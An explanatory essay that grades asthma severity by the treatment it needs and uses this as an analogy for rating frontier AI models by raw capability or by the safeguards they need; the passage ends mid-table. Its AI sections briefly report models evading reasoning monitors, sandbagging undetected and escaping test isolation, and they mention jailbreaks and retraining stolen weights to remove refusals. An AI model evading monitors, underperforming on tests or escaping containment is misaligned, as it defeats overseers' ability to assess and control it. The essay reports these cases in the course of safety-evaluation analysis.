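# Rating AI risk by the safeguards a model needs: the example of asthma severity

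## How doctors grade asthma by the treatment it needs

Asthma is a long-term disease of the airways, the tubes that carry air into the lungs. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate or severe. Under current guidelines, the grade is based on how much treatment a patient needs to keep the disease under control, however bad the symptoms were before treatment. People who rate the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar choice. Developers test these models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as giving expert help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they put safeguards around them. A rating could describe what a model can do without its safeguards, or how extensive the safeguards need to be. Rating models by the safeguards they need is an idea that still has to be examined, not an established scheme. The asthma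 grades have exact definitions and have been revised over about thirty years.

### The disease and its treatment

In asthma, inflammation swells the lining of the airways, and the muscle around them tightens too easily. This causes wheezing, coughing, shortness of breath and chest tightness that come and go. When symptoms worsen beyond the patient's usual variation, doctors call this an exacerbation, or attack. *Observational vignette study to examine patient and healthcare provider perceived impact* repeats a widely used definition of an attack as an episode that troubles the patient and requires a change of treatment. Attacks can be fatal. Bousquet, Mantzouranis and colleagues (2010), in *Uniform definition of asthma severity, control, and exacerbations*, estimate that around 300 million people worldwide have asthma and around 250,000 die early from it each year.

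Doctors treat asthma mainly with two kinds of inhaled drug, bronchodilators and corticosteroids. Bronchodilators relax the airway muscle. Short-acting ones, such as salbutamol, bring relief within minutes and wear off within hours, while long-acting ones keep the airways open for half a day or more. Corticosteroids reduce airway inflammation and lower the risk of attacks, which bronchodilators alone do not do. A patient who relies on a bronchodilator alone can therefore feel well while the inflammation continues. Many patients take a corticosteroid and a long-acting bronchodilator in one inhaler, a combination that guidelines abbreviate to ICS-LABA. One long-acting bronchodilator, formoterol, also works fast, so an inhaler that combines it with a corticosteroid can be used both as daily treatment and to relieve symptoms when they occur.

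The Global Initiative for Asthma (GINA), an international body that publishes a yearly strategy for managing the disease, arranges these drugs in five steps for adults and adolescents. On the lowest steps, a patient either uses a low-dose corticosteroid-formoterol inhaler only when symptoms appear, or takes a low-dose corticosteroid and keeps a short-acting bronchodilator for relief. Step 3 is typically a low-dose ICS-LABA combination, and Step 4 a medium-dose one. If Step 4 doesn't control the asthma, the patient sees a specialist, who can consider high doses, additional drugs and biologics, which are antibodies that block particular parts of the immune response. For budesonide, a common corticosteroid, a high dose is more than 800 micrograms a day. Doctors move a patient up the steps when the asthma is poorly controlled, and back down after some months of good control.

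### Control and severity

Asthma control is how well a patient's current treatment is limiting their symptoms and risk of attacks. According to the Severe Asthma Toolkit, an Australian website for clinicians, well-controlled asthma means symptoms no more than twice a week, no waking at night, no limit on normal activity and a low risk of flare-ups.

Doctors need to assess the risk of attacks separately from symptoms, which are an unreliable guide to it. GINA's *Global Strategy for Asthma Management and Prevention* (2025) gives several reasons. Bronchodilators used alone can make symptoms go away without reducing the inflammation, and so can placebos. Some patients hardly notice that their airways have narrowed. Others have few symptoms from week to week but have an attack when they catch a virus. GINA advises doctors not to combine symptoms and attack risk into one score, because the two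 may have different causes and need different treatments.

Asthma severity is how much treatment it takes to reach control and keep it. A patient can therefore have severe symptoms without having severe asthma, or have severe asthma and no symptoms. Control can change within a week, when pollen is high or a patient forgets the inhaler, but severity defined this way changes slowly. The Severe Asthma Toolkit reports that about 45 percent of Australian adults with asthma have uncontrolled symptoms, whereas severe asthma is usually estimated at 5 to 10 percent of all patients. Most people with uncontrolled asthma do not have severe asthma. They have too little treatment, are not taking it properly, or have something else making them ill.

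### How the grade moved from symptoms to treatment

Doctors used to grade asthma severity by the patient's condition before treatment. GINA's 1995 guideline took this approach, and the American guidelines of the period used a similar chart. The Merck Manuals' *Classification of Asthma Severity* still includes a version with four grades. Asthma is intermittent if symptoms occur on no more than two days a week, mild persistent if they occur more often but not daily, moderate persistent if they occur every day, and severe persistent if they occur throughout the day. Night waking, use of relief inhalers and lung function also count. An adult who can blow out less than 60 percent of the expected volume of air in one second is graded severe, and one who can blow out 60 to 80 percent is graded moderate.

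But doctors used much the same signs to judge whether treatment was working, and researchers and clinicians began applying the chart to patients who were already on medication. A patient who was well because of strong drugs then looked just like a patient with mild asthma. In 2002 GINA tried to fix this by including treatment in the grade. Each step of current treatment raised the grade by one level, so a person with the signs of mild persistent asthma who was already taking a low-dose corticosteroid counted as moderate. The scheme was complicated and was never widely adopted.

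A more basic objection was that the state of a patient's asthma before treatment is a poor guide to how much treatment they will need. Two patients with identical symptoms can respond quite differently, with one settling on a low dose while the other stays ill on high doses of several drugs. Doctors also can't easily reassess the untreated asthma later, because they would have to withdraw the patient's medicine for weeks, which would be unethical.

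A joint task force of the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society published new definitions of asthma control, severity and exacerbations in *An official American Thoracic Society/European Respiratory Society statement* (Reddel, Taylor and colleagues, 2009). GINA credits the task force with the concept that most guidelines now share, in which doctors judge severity in retrospect, from the level of treatment that control required. *Assessment of asthma control and asthma exacerbations*, a review of findings from a large American patient registry, shows how much the definition of severity changed while the registry was running. When the registry opened in 2001, the national guidelines defined severity by symptoms, limits on activity, use of rescue medication and frequency of attacks. By the time of the review, GINA classed asthma as severe if it required high-intensity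 treatment or if such treatment failed to control it.

A 2010 paper from a World Health Organization (WHO) consultation held in April 2009 gave a partly different definition, for reasons related to poor countries that are discussed below. In 2014 the two lung societies issued a guideline that still defined severe asthma by treatment. As *Update on Pediatric asthma management* summarizes it, asthma is severe if keeping it under control takes a high-dose inhaled corticosteroid plus a second regular drug, or if it stays uncontrolled despite both.

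GINA's 2026 edition, published in May, appears not to have changed the concept. Galloway's *GINA 2026* (2026) still describes the assessment of severity as retrospective. Guideline Central's *May 2026 GINA Asthma Guideline Spotlight* (2026) does not include a new definition of severity in its list of the main revisions. O'Rourke's *GINA axes SABA-only for children in 2026 update* (2026) reports that Helen Reddel, the lead author of the 2009 statement and now GINA's chair, named acute asthma, reliever therapy and inhaler technique as the areas of most important change. The paediatric update words the 2026 criterion for severe asthma a little differently, as a requirement for treatment at Steps 4 to 5 during the previous year, but the criterion is still based on the treatment required.

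### Mild, moderate and severe

GINA's 2025 text defines mild asthma as asthma that is well controlled with low-intensity treatment, meaning either a low-dose corticosteroid-formoterol inhaler used as needed, or a low-dose corticosteroid plus a short-acting bronchodilator as needed. Moderate asthma is well controlled with Step 3 or Step 4 treatment, for example a low- or medium-dose inhaled corticosteroid combined with a long-acting bronchodilator.

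Asthma is graded severe if it "requires high-dose ICS-LABA to prevent it from becoming uncontrolled" or if it "remains uncontrolled despite optimized treatment with high-dose ICS-LABA". The grade therefore covers some patients who feel well and some who are very ill, all of whom need at least the strongest standard treatment. In its advice for clinical practice, GINA also counts asthma as severe if it needs biologic therapy. When a patient does well on a biologic, GINA recommends that doctors record both that the asthma is severe and that it is well controlled on the named drug, so successful treatment does not lower the grade.

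The word "optimized" excludes the many patients who stay ill on strong prescriptions because they skip doses, use the inhaler wrongly, or have another condition, such as chronic sinus disease or obesity, that keeps the symptoms going. GINA calls this difficult-to-treat asthma and advises doctors not to label it severe, since correcting the problem may bring it under control. Some writers use the term more broadly. *From Quiet Asthma to Clinical Remission*, for example, applies it to every patient whose asthma is uncontrolled on a medium- or high-dose prescription, before anyone has established the cause. The narrower sense is the useful one for grading, because it distinguishes asthma that resists treatment from asthma that hasn't been properly treated.

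The treatment a patient needs can also differ from the treatment a doctor prescribes. Epidemiologists and designers of clinical trials often class patients as mild, moderate or severe by the treatment step their doctors have prescribed. GINA objects that this assumes the prescription fits the patient, though doctors often prescribe too little treatment or too much. If a cautious doctor put every patient on a high dose, this method would class them all as severe, including those who needed only a low dose.

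### When a doctor can read the grade

Grading asthma by its response to treatment takes time. GINA asks for at least several months because patients improve gradually. With regular inhaled corticosteroids, lung function begins to improve within days but levels off only after about two months. Average peak flow, a simpler measure of how hard the patient can blow, keeps rising for about three months. A doctor who judged the treatment in its second week might conclude that it was too weak when it was still taking effect.

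The patient must also have reached good control, and the doctor must then have reduced the treatment to the lowest dose that maintains it. Good control shows that the current dose is enough, but the doctor can only find out whether half would also be enough by reducing it and watching. In the procedure described in Galloway's summary of the 2026 strategy, the doctor waits until symptoms have been well controlled and lung function stable for at least three months, then considers cutting the corticosteroid dose by 25 to 50 percent, which is safe for most patients. Before cutting it, the doctor records the patient's condition, supplies a written action plan, and makes sure that the patient has enough medicine at home to return to the old dose if the asthma gets worse.

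If a patient's asthma never comes under control, the doctor can't try stepping treatment down. GINA then allows the severe grade if the asthma has stayed uncontrolled through at least several months of optimized maximal therapy. This exception applies only at the top of the scale, so a patient who is still wheezing on Step 3 has no grade yet. If the diagnosis is right and the patient takes the medicine correctly, the doctor can infer that Step 3 is too little and that the asthma is not mild, but whether it is moderate or severe depends on how it responds to the higher steps.

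### Three patients

Three invented patients show how the rules work.

Ruth has symptoms every day, wakes at night about twice a week, and has never taken a corticosteroid. On the old chart her asthma would count as moderate persistent. Her doctor starts her on a daily low-dose ICS-LABA inhaler, and within three months the symptoms have almost gone. If the doctor graded her asthma at this point, it would be moderate, because she is well controlled on Step 3. Instead the doctor steps her down to a low-dose corticosteroid-formoterol inhaler that she uses only as needed, and over the following months she stays well. Her daily symptoms did put her at risk of an attack, but her asthma is mild because it takes very little treatment to control.

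Daniel has had no symptoms for a year. He takes a high-dose ICS-LABA every morning and evening, never misses a dose and uses the inhaler correctly. His doctor has twice tried to reduce this to a medium dose. Each time, Daniel was waking breathless within weeks and recovered when he went back to the high dose. Because he needs the high dose, his asthma is graded as severe, even though it is well controlled. Someone who met Daniel today and Ruth before her treatment would almost certainly guess their grades the wrong way round. If Daniel had stayed well on the medium dose, his grade would have been moderate, although he would have felt no different.

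Ines has the same symptoms that Ruth had at the start, and treats them with only a salbutamol inhaler. Her asthma is clearly uncontrolled, but it has no grade. It may come under control on a low dose, as Ruth's did, or need as much treatment as Daniel's, or keep causing attacks even on the strongest treatment, so the missing grade doesn't mean she is safe. Her doctor can choose a starting dose from her symptoms and lung function without knowing which of these will happen.

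Patients can stay in this position for a long time. *Case Report* describes a child whose severe asthma symptoms followed an inhalational exposure during an earthquake. The child was hospitalized five times. Two admissions resulted directly from lapses in access to medication, and tests found a common respiratory virus during three. To characterize the severity fully, the doctors would have had to optimize treatment for a period, confirm during that time that the child was taking the medicine and using the inhaler properly, and test lung function. They lost contact with the family before they could do any of this.

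### The WHO's "untreated severe asthma"

Ines's situation is normal in much of the world, where patients cannot get or afford inhaled corticosteroids. Under a strict treatment-based definition, only people who have had months of good treatment can be classed as having severe asthma. A country without the medicines would therefore record almost no severe asthma, even if many people there were dying of the disease.

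The WHO consultation avoided this by starting from the danger to the patient. Bousquet and colleagues define severe asthma by the patient's current level of control and risks, as uncontrolled asthma that can lead to frequent severe attacks or death, harm from the medication, or lasting damage such as impaired lung function. They divide it into untreated, difficult-to-treat and treatment-resistant severe asthma. The treatment-resistant group closely matches GINA's severe grade and includes patients like Daniel, who keep control only on the highest level of treatment. He fits the general definition less well, because it begins with the word "uncontrolled".

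The WHO added a category called untreated severe asthma. GINA explains it as uncontrolled asthma in patients who take no corticosteroid-containing treatment, and mentions it as a category for low-resource countries that lack effective medicines. JACI Online (2010), the blog of the journal that published the consultation's paper, found that the paper made a good case for assessing severity before therapy as well as during it, because access to care and medicines is a problem in developing countries. A health ministry can learn from the category that people are in danger and lack medicine, but not how much medicine each of them will need. Many would probably prove to have mild or moderate asthma in GINA's sense, since illness from asthma falls dramatically where inhaled corticosteroids become available. The lung societies' 2014 guideline left the category out because it was written mainly for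 countries where patients can get the drugs. In medicine, "severe" can therefore still refer to either the danger an untreated patient is in or the amount of treatment a patient requires.

### The matching terms for AI

Most of these ideas have rough counterparts in AI risk. Raw capability is what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability with safeguards off. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, limit who has access, monitor use, or isolate the model from the internet and other systems. They can also protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run a copy without safeguards.

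Applied safeguards are the ones in place, which may be more or less than the model needs. The risk left after applying them is the remaining risk, or residual risk. Tolerable risk is the level a decision-maker has agreed to accept, and needed safeguards are the least demanding set that reduces the risk to that level.

Developers and regulators use three further terms when making decisions. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A provisional rating is one a developer assigns before the evidence is complete, because the developer cannot yet rule out a higher level.

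| Asthma | AI |
|---|---|
| Symptoms before treatment | Raw capability |
| Treatment | Safeguards |
| The treatment a patient is actually taking | Applied safeguards |
| Good control | Remaining risk at or below the tolerable level |
| Severity, read from the lowest treatment that keeps control | Needed safeguards |

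## What the asthma definition does well and badly in practice

Grading asthma by the treatment it needs is much more useful for severe asthma than for mild asthma. GINA, which supports the definition, describes it as "mainly relevant to, and useful for, severe asthma" and advises doctors to avoid the term "mild asthma" where they can. Researchers often misapply the definition by grading patients on the treatment they are prescribed rather than the treatment they need. Biologics have made grading harder, because some patients who take them need very little inhaled medicine.

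### Who needs a specialist

The severe grade helps doctors decide which patients to refer. Someone who stays ill despite taking a high-dose ICS-LABA correctly has already tried the strongest standard inhaler. A specialist can investigate what kind of inflammation the patient has and whether a biologic might help.

Some patients benefit greatly from benralizumab, an injected antibody that depletes eosinophils, the white blood cells that contribute to many asthma attacks. Two trials, SIROCCO and CALIMA, added benralizumab or a placebo to the high-dose inhalers of about 2,500 patients with severe, uncontrolled asthma. Among patients with high eosinophil counts, *A Narrative Review of Biologic Therapies for Type 2 Inflammation* reports 0.74 attacks a year on benralizumab against 1.52 on placebo in SIROCCO, and 0.73 against 1.01 in CALIMA. A smaller trial, ZONDA, enrolled 220 people who depended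 on corticosteroid tablets, which can cause diabetes, brittle bones and cataracts over time. According to *Biological functions and clinical efficacy of IL-5/IL-5Rα-targeted therapies across eosinophilia-associated diseases*, patients on benralizumab cut their median tablet dose by 75 percent, compared with 25 percent on placebo.

### How few difficult cases are severe

Before referring a patient for a biologic, a doctor should deal with the very common problems that make asthma difficult to treat. According to GINA, up to 80 percent of patients in the community have poor inhaler technique. *Prevalence of modifiable factors limiting treatment efficacy of poorly controlled asthma patients* examined 1,682 people whom primary-care doctors had referred to a specialist for the first time. About 77 percent were not taking their medicine reliably, 36 percent had an inadequate prescription, and 17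 percent made critical mistakes with the inhaler. The last figure is far below GINA's, presumably because many errors of technique are not critical. An inadequate prescription had the strongest association with poor control, so in some cases the doctor's choice of treatment needed correcting.

Hekking and colleagues (2015) estimated how many patients remain once these problems are excluded. They searched Dutch pharmacy records covering about 500,000 people for adults prescribed high-intensity treatment, meaning either a high-dose inhaled corticosteroid with a long-acting bronchodilator, or a medium to high dose with corticosteroid tablets as well. They sent questionnaires to 5,002 of these adults and analyzed 2,312 of them to confirm the diagnosis and measure control. They counted patients as adherent if they had filled at least 80 percent of their prescriptions, and checked inhaler technique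 in a random sample of 60 adherent patients.

According to the Severe Asthma Toolkit, 23.5 percent of all asthma patients were on high-intensity treatment, and 17.4 percent of all patients were on it and still poorly controlled. Only about 3.6 percent were poorly controlled despite taking the medicine reliably and using the inhaler correctly. Roughly four out of five poorly controlled patients on high-intensity treatment were therefore missing doses or misusing the inhaler, which might have been corrected.

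The estimate is limited because fewer than half of the questionnaires entered the analysis, and the figure for inhaler technique rests on 60 people. *Severe asthma in South Africa* adds that the result may not apply elsewhere, because the Dutch have compulsory health insurance and easy access to care, and most of the patients were of European ancestry. The count also leaves out patients like Daniel, who are well only because they take a high dose. About 6 percent of all patients were on high-intensity treatment and were not poorly controlled. Some of them would have severe asthma under GINA's definition and others would have done just as well on less medicine, but the survey can't distinguish them because nobody had tried reducing the dose.

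Specialist clinics for children have found a similar pattern. *Severe Asthma*, a review covering adults and children, reports that fewer than half of the children referred to one such clinic with difficult asthma turned out to have severe asthma. The proportion later fell to around 20 percent as assessment improved, particularly in monitoring whether children took their medicine. The number of severe cases a clinic finds therefore depends partly on how carefully it checks for missed doses.

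The *Nordic consensus statement on the systematic assessment and management of possible severe asthma* says that doctors do not routinely check adherence and inhaler technique. Trials of biologics have a similar problem. According to GINA, most enroll patients whose asthma is uncontrolled on medium- or high-dose treatment, and investigators rarely look for correctable causes of poor control first. Some participants in these trials of drugs for severe asthma may therefore have had difficult-to-treat asthma instead.

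### The trouble with "mild asthma"

For mild asthma, the grade comes too late to guide the choice of treatment. Ines, the patient with only a salbutamol inhaler, needs a prescription now, but her doctor could call her asthma mild only after finding a treatment that works.

GINA also sees little value in the mild grade for deciding on further treatment. In trials of corticosteroid-formoterol inhalers used only as needed, researchers looked for signs at the outset that would identify patients who should take a corticosteroid every day instead. Daily reliever use, low lung function, previous attacks, blood eosinophils and exhaled nitric oxide (a marker of airway inflammation) did not identify them. GINA therefore tells doctors to base treatment on the trial evidence for each option and the patient's current symptoms, attack risk and preferences.

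Experts do not agree on where mild asthma ends. Some would require lung function of at least 80 percent of the predicted value for a mild grade. Some would rule out that grade for 12 months after any attack. But a virus or an allergen can cause an isolated attack, and there is too little research on the airways to show whether one attack means worse underlying disease.

GINA's most urgent objection is that patients, clinicians and health policy makers often take "mild" to mean that the patient is at low risk and doesn't need a corticosteroid. Yet up to 30 percent of asthma attacks and deaths occur in people with infrequent symptoms, such as less than once a week or only during strenuous exercise. Low-dose inhaled corticosteroids, or low-dose corticosteroid-formoterol as needed, reduce the risk of a severe attack by half to two-thirds compared with a short-acting bronchodilator alone. Galloway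 reports that as-needed budesonide-formoterol reduced moderate to severe attacks by nearly half in the CARE study of children aged 5 to 15.

The 30 percent figure is a share of all attacks and deaths, and a large group can account for that share even if each person in it has a fairly small chance of an attack. It also refers to people with infrequent symptoms, which is the everyday meaning of "mild", whereas a person with mild asthma under the treatment-based definition is already taking a corticosteroid. The figure is therefore strong evidence against leaving people with few symptoms on salbutamol alone, but it does not show that the treatment-based grade is an inaccurate guide to risk. GINA's complaint is about the word "mild", and it applies "regardless of how it is defined", because a patient who hears the word will not usually know that the doctor means "mild as long as you keep taking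 this".

South African doctors have raised the same concern. Lalloo, Kalla and colleagues (2021), in *Guidelines for the management of asthma in adults and adolescents*, report that South Africa has one of the world's highest recorded asthma death rates even though inhaled corticosteroids are available throughout its health system. They recommend a corticosteroid for patients with "so-called 'mild' asthma" too.

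GINA has not found a good replacement for the term "mild asthma". For teaching, it suggests "apparently mild asthma", but warns that in some languages a translator could easily turn this into "obviously mild asthma". It is still consulting patients, clinicians, companies and regulators. The 2025 strategy still uses "mild asthma" in other chapters. According to Galloway's summary, the 2026 edition repeats the advice to avoid the term.

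### Treatment prescribed and treatment needed

A large database usually shows what doctors prescribed, but gives little evidence of whether it was the right amount. *Uncontrolled asthma across GINA treatment steps 2 − 5* (2021) used American insurance claims from 2010 to 2016 to study 517,738 patients aged six and over. The researchers used the treatment step as a proxy for severity. They judged control by attacks, how often patients used short-acting bronchodilators, and whether doctors moved them to stronger treatment.

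| Treatment step | Severity assigned | Patients with uncontrolled asthma | Attacks per patient per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mild | 19.8% | 0.26 |
| 3 | Moderate | 44.8% | 0.32 |
| 4 | Severe | 49.3% | 0.36 |
| 5 | Severe | 58.6% | 0.29 |

The researchers said they assigned severity by the treatment needed to achieve control, but many of these patients had not achieved control. Under GINA's definition, a fifth of the "mild" group and almost half of the "moderate" group had no grade yet. Some may have needed much stronger treatment, while others may only have needed to take the medicine they already had. Among patients with uncontrolled asthma, the "mild" group made the most emergency visits for asthma, 0.40 a year compared with 0.22 to 0.34 on the higher steps. The researchers thought inadequate treatment might explain this. About 78 percent of the Step 2 patients were taking only a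 leukotriene receptor antagonist, an anti-inflammatory drug that is not a corticosteroid.

Patients on Step 5 had fewer attacks than those on Step 4. The researchers suggest that they may have underestimated the Step 5 attack rate because that group was smaller, or that stronger treatment was preventing attacks. Three-quarters of the Step 5 patients were taking a biologic on top of Step 4 treatment, so the second explanation is plausible. If it is right, we can't infer much from a low attack rate in this group about how ill the patients would be without the drugs.

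The proxy can also change a patient's grade when only the prescription has changed. The paper describes a patient who starts a medium-dose corticosteroid in March 2012, adds a long-acting bronchodilator in January 2013 and stops the bronchodilator that October. The patient's asthma counts as moderate in the first period and severe in the second. It may have got worse, or the first prescription may have been too weak all along. Over-treatment is harder to detect, because the asthma of a patient on twice the necessary dose looks well controlled.

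Estimates of how common severe asthma is vary for related reasons. An Italian analysis, *Prevalence of severe asthma according to the drug regulatory agency perspective*, compares its results with prescription-based estimates of 8.1 percent of asthma patients in Denmark and about 5 percent in Israel. The Danish study required a high-dose ICS-LABA with another regular drug, or a biologic. The Italian analysis accepted a medium dose but counted only patients who took their medicine reliably. The populations may also differ, but the differences in the rules make it impossible to tell by how much.

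GINA advises researchers who lack clinical details to report the treatment ("patients prescribed a short-acting bronchodilator without an inhaled corticosteroid") and not infer severity from it ("mild asthma"). It also asks them to name the type of drug and not just the step, because steps change between editions and differ between guidelines. The American study, for example, followed GINA's 2017 edition and classed everyone on Step 4 as severe, including the nearly half of that group who took a medium-dose ICS-LABA. Under GINA's 2025 text, their asthma would count as moderate if it were well controlled.

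For clinical trials, where researchers can examine the patients, GINA recommends describing patients by both their treatment and their level of control. A trial might enroll patients who are "uncontrolled despite a medium-dose ICS-LABA", which is clearer than "patients with moderate asthma" and will still make sense if the grades change.

Some researchers prefer a composite score, such as the Composite Asthma Severity Index described in *Difficult vs. Severe Asthma* (Licari, Brambilla and colleagues, 2018). The index runs from 0 to 20 and combines daytime and night-time symptoms, lung function, attacks and the amount of regular medication. Two children with the same symptoms get different scores if one needs much more medicine. Licari and colleagues consider the index useful in research, but say it needs validation in a larger population and that its place in ordinary clinics is unclear.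 A middling score could also belong to either a sick child on little treatment or a healthy-looking child on a lot, an ambiguity that GINA's descriptions avoid.

### When a biologic takes over from the inhaler

Doctors used to call severe asthma "refractory" because it responded poorly to high-dose inhaled treatment. GINA considers the word out of date because such asthma may respond well to a biologic. But some patients who respond can then reduce their inhaled medicine, so their inhaler dose no longer shows how severe their asthma is.

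The SHAMAL trial tested how far patients on benralizumab could reduce their inhaled corticosteroids. Healio's *Patients on benralizumab for asthma maintain control with reduced corticosteroid doses* (2024) describes 168 adults whose severe eosinophilic asthma was controlled with benralizumab and high-dose inhaled corticosteroids. The researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to reduce their corticosteroid-formoterol treatment in stages over 32 weeks and 43 to stay on the high dose. Everyone continued benralizumab, and a 16-week maintenance period followed. The trial was open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was reducing their dose.

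By the end of the reduction period, 92 percent of the reduction group had lowered their dose. About 61 percent had given up daily inhaled treatment and used corticosteroid-formoterol only for relief. Over the whole trial, both groups averaged 0.14 attacks a year. The patients on reliever treatment alone still took about six inhalations a week on average, each containing a corticosteroid. King's College London's *Major breakthrough for severe asthma treatment* (2023), which names AstraZeneca as the funder, therefore overstates the result when it says that more than 60 percent of patients could stop all use of inhaled steroids.

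The patients' lungs did worse than the attack rate suggests. The volume of air they could blow out in one second fell by an average of 89 millilitres in the reduction group and rose by 6 in the group that stayed on the high dose. Exhaled nitric oxide rose by 23 parts per billion in the reduction group and by 3 in the high-dose group. The changes were largest in patients who had reduced to reliever treatment alone, whose one-second volume fell by 147 millilitres.

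Whether these patients needed the higher dose depends on which outcomes count as control. *Advancing Remission in Severe Asthma With Benralizumab* reports a later analysis of the same trial. When remission meant no attacks, no corticosteroid tablets and a low symptom score, 85 percent of the reduction group achieved it, compared with 91 percent of those who stayed on the high dose. When the definition also required lung function to have fallen by less than 10 percent, the figures were 56 and 75 percent. GINA treats the fall in lung function and the rise in nitric oxide as signs of under-dosing. It allows doctors to try reducing the inhaled dose after three to six months of good control on a biologic, but advises against stopping regular inhaled corticosteroids completely.

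A patient who does well on benralizumab and an as-needed inhaler uses the same inhaled treatment as Ruth, whose asthma is mild. GINA still classes this patient's asthma as severe because it requires a biologic. That is sensible, but it depends on judging a biologic to be stronger treatment than a high-dose inhaler. One injection every eight weeks might well be the lighter treatment in side effects or daily effort.

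The best support for GINA's choice comes from patients who stop their biologic. In a double-blind trial of another biologic, mepolizumab, patients who stopped were significantly more likely to have a severe attack within 12 months than those who continued. Few trials have tested withdrawal, and some patients stay well after it, but many evidently still have severe asthma while the drug is controlling it.

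### Why doctors keep the definition

GINA continues to support the treatment-based definition of severe asthma, and most of the objections do not apply to that use. The confusion over "mild" is largely about terminology, and researchers who infer severity from prescriptions are not following the definition. Their shortcut is understandable, because grading asthma properly takes months of monitored treatment, which nobody can reconstruct from the insurance claims of half a million people.

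Returning to grading by symptoms would bring back older problems. *Can asthma control be improved by understanding the patient's perspective?* (Horne, Price and colleagues, 2007) cites a study in which respiratory specialists read the same case histories and disagreed considerably about how severe the asthma was. In some trials, symptoms, lung function and blood tests also failed to identify the patients who needed daily corticosteroids, which suggests that doctors often cannot predict treatment needs by any method.

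The evidence from asthma supports identifying severe disease by how much treatment a patient needs, if doctors have checked that the patient is taking the treatment properly. It does not support treating a mild grade as a sign of safety, because the patient's risk may rise if they stop taking the corticosteroid. A prescription is weak evidence of what a patient needs until someone has tried a lower dose or seen the current one fail despite proper use. Even a carefully established grade depends on which drugs are available and which outcomes doctors count as control.

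## The case for rating AI models by raw capability

Rating a model by raw capability is like grading asthma by the symptoms before treatment. Testers switch the safeguards off, find the most dangerous things the model can do, and rate it on those. Doctors gave up this approach, but most AI developers with a published safety policy use it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to define risk tiers by what models can do, though they may add other measures. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

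### Why start with capability

The best argument for using raw capability is that it lets a developer rate a model early. Testers can examine a model during training, before anyone has built the safeguards for its release. If the developer had to learn which safeguards were sufficient before rating the model, it would be in the same position as the doctor treating Ines, whose asthma has no grade because she is not yet on any treatment. The model might be very dangerous, and the developer would have no rating when it most needed one.

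Developers can also tell when a model is approaching a threshold. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross one, without waiting for a formal finding that it has. It did so in June 2025, as its models approached its first biological threshold. The EU code encourages the same foresight by requiring at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

A capability rating also doesn't depend on safeguards that may fail. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's refusals, so a safeguard that worked last month may not work today. Monitoring can weaken too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a model released in September 2026, has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. When testers instructed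 Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A developer that had given the model a lower rating because of the monitoring would now have to reconsider that rating.

The argument is stronger when theft is considered. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The raw capability rating describes what the thief would have. The only safeguard relevant to this risk is the security meant to prevent the theft.

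Outsiders can also use capability ratings. A government institute can give the same test to models from several companies, even if the companies use different safeguards and keep some details secret.

### How developers make the rating

The procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability most closely if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. It currently does this for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

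For each of these areas, OpenAI sets capability thresholds at which the harm would become meaningfully more likely. Testers then try to find out whether the model has reached them.

Testing the public version of a model through ordinary conversation would understate what it can do, because the model would refuse many of the questions and lack useful tools. Testers therefore have to draw out its full ability, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If the company planned to release the weights, its testers might also have to retrain the model as an attacker would.

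Microsoft's policy, which METR quotes, shows why a model has to be rated without its refusals. Its "low" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a model that "does not respond to queries" about such attacks. Read literally, this would give the lowest rating to an extremely knowledgeable model that had learned to refuse. Anyone who removed the refusals would have a far more dangerous model than the rating suggested.

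OpenAI uses both automated tests and slower expert investigations. For the automated tests, it sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. The expert investigations can include laboratory studies and attempts by specialists to misuse the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research. It considers all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, rather than relying on a score alone. OpenAI's top leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

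Doctors can't ethically withdraw treatment just to see the untreated disease, but AI testers can switch off the safeguards on one copy of a model while the public copy keeps them. This carries some risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models got past the controls meant to isolate them while running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full cyber abilities.

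The tests can also miss capabilities. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds may bring out more later. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the system card, Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. In such cases, OpenAI's policy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or else assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

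### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, such as known biological weapons. A model with Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. In the cyber thresholds below, an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a software flaw, a zero-day is a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have set up to resist attack.

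| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full process of making a biological threat with connected equipment and no human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
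| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

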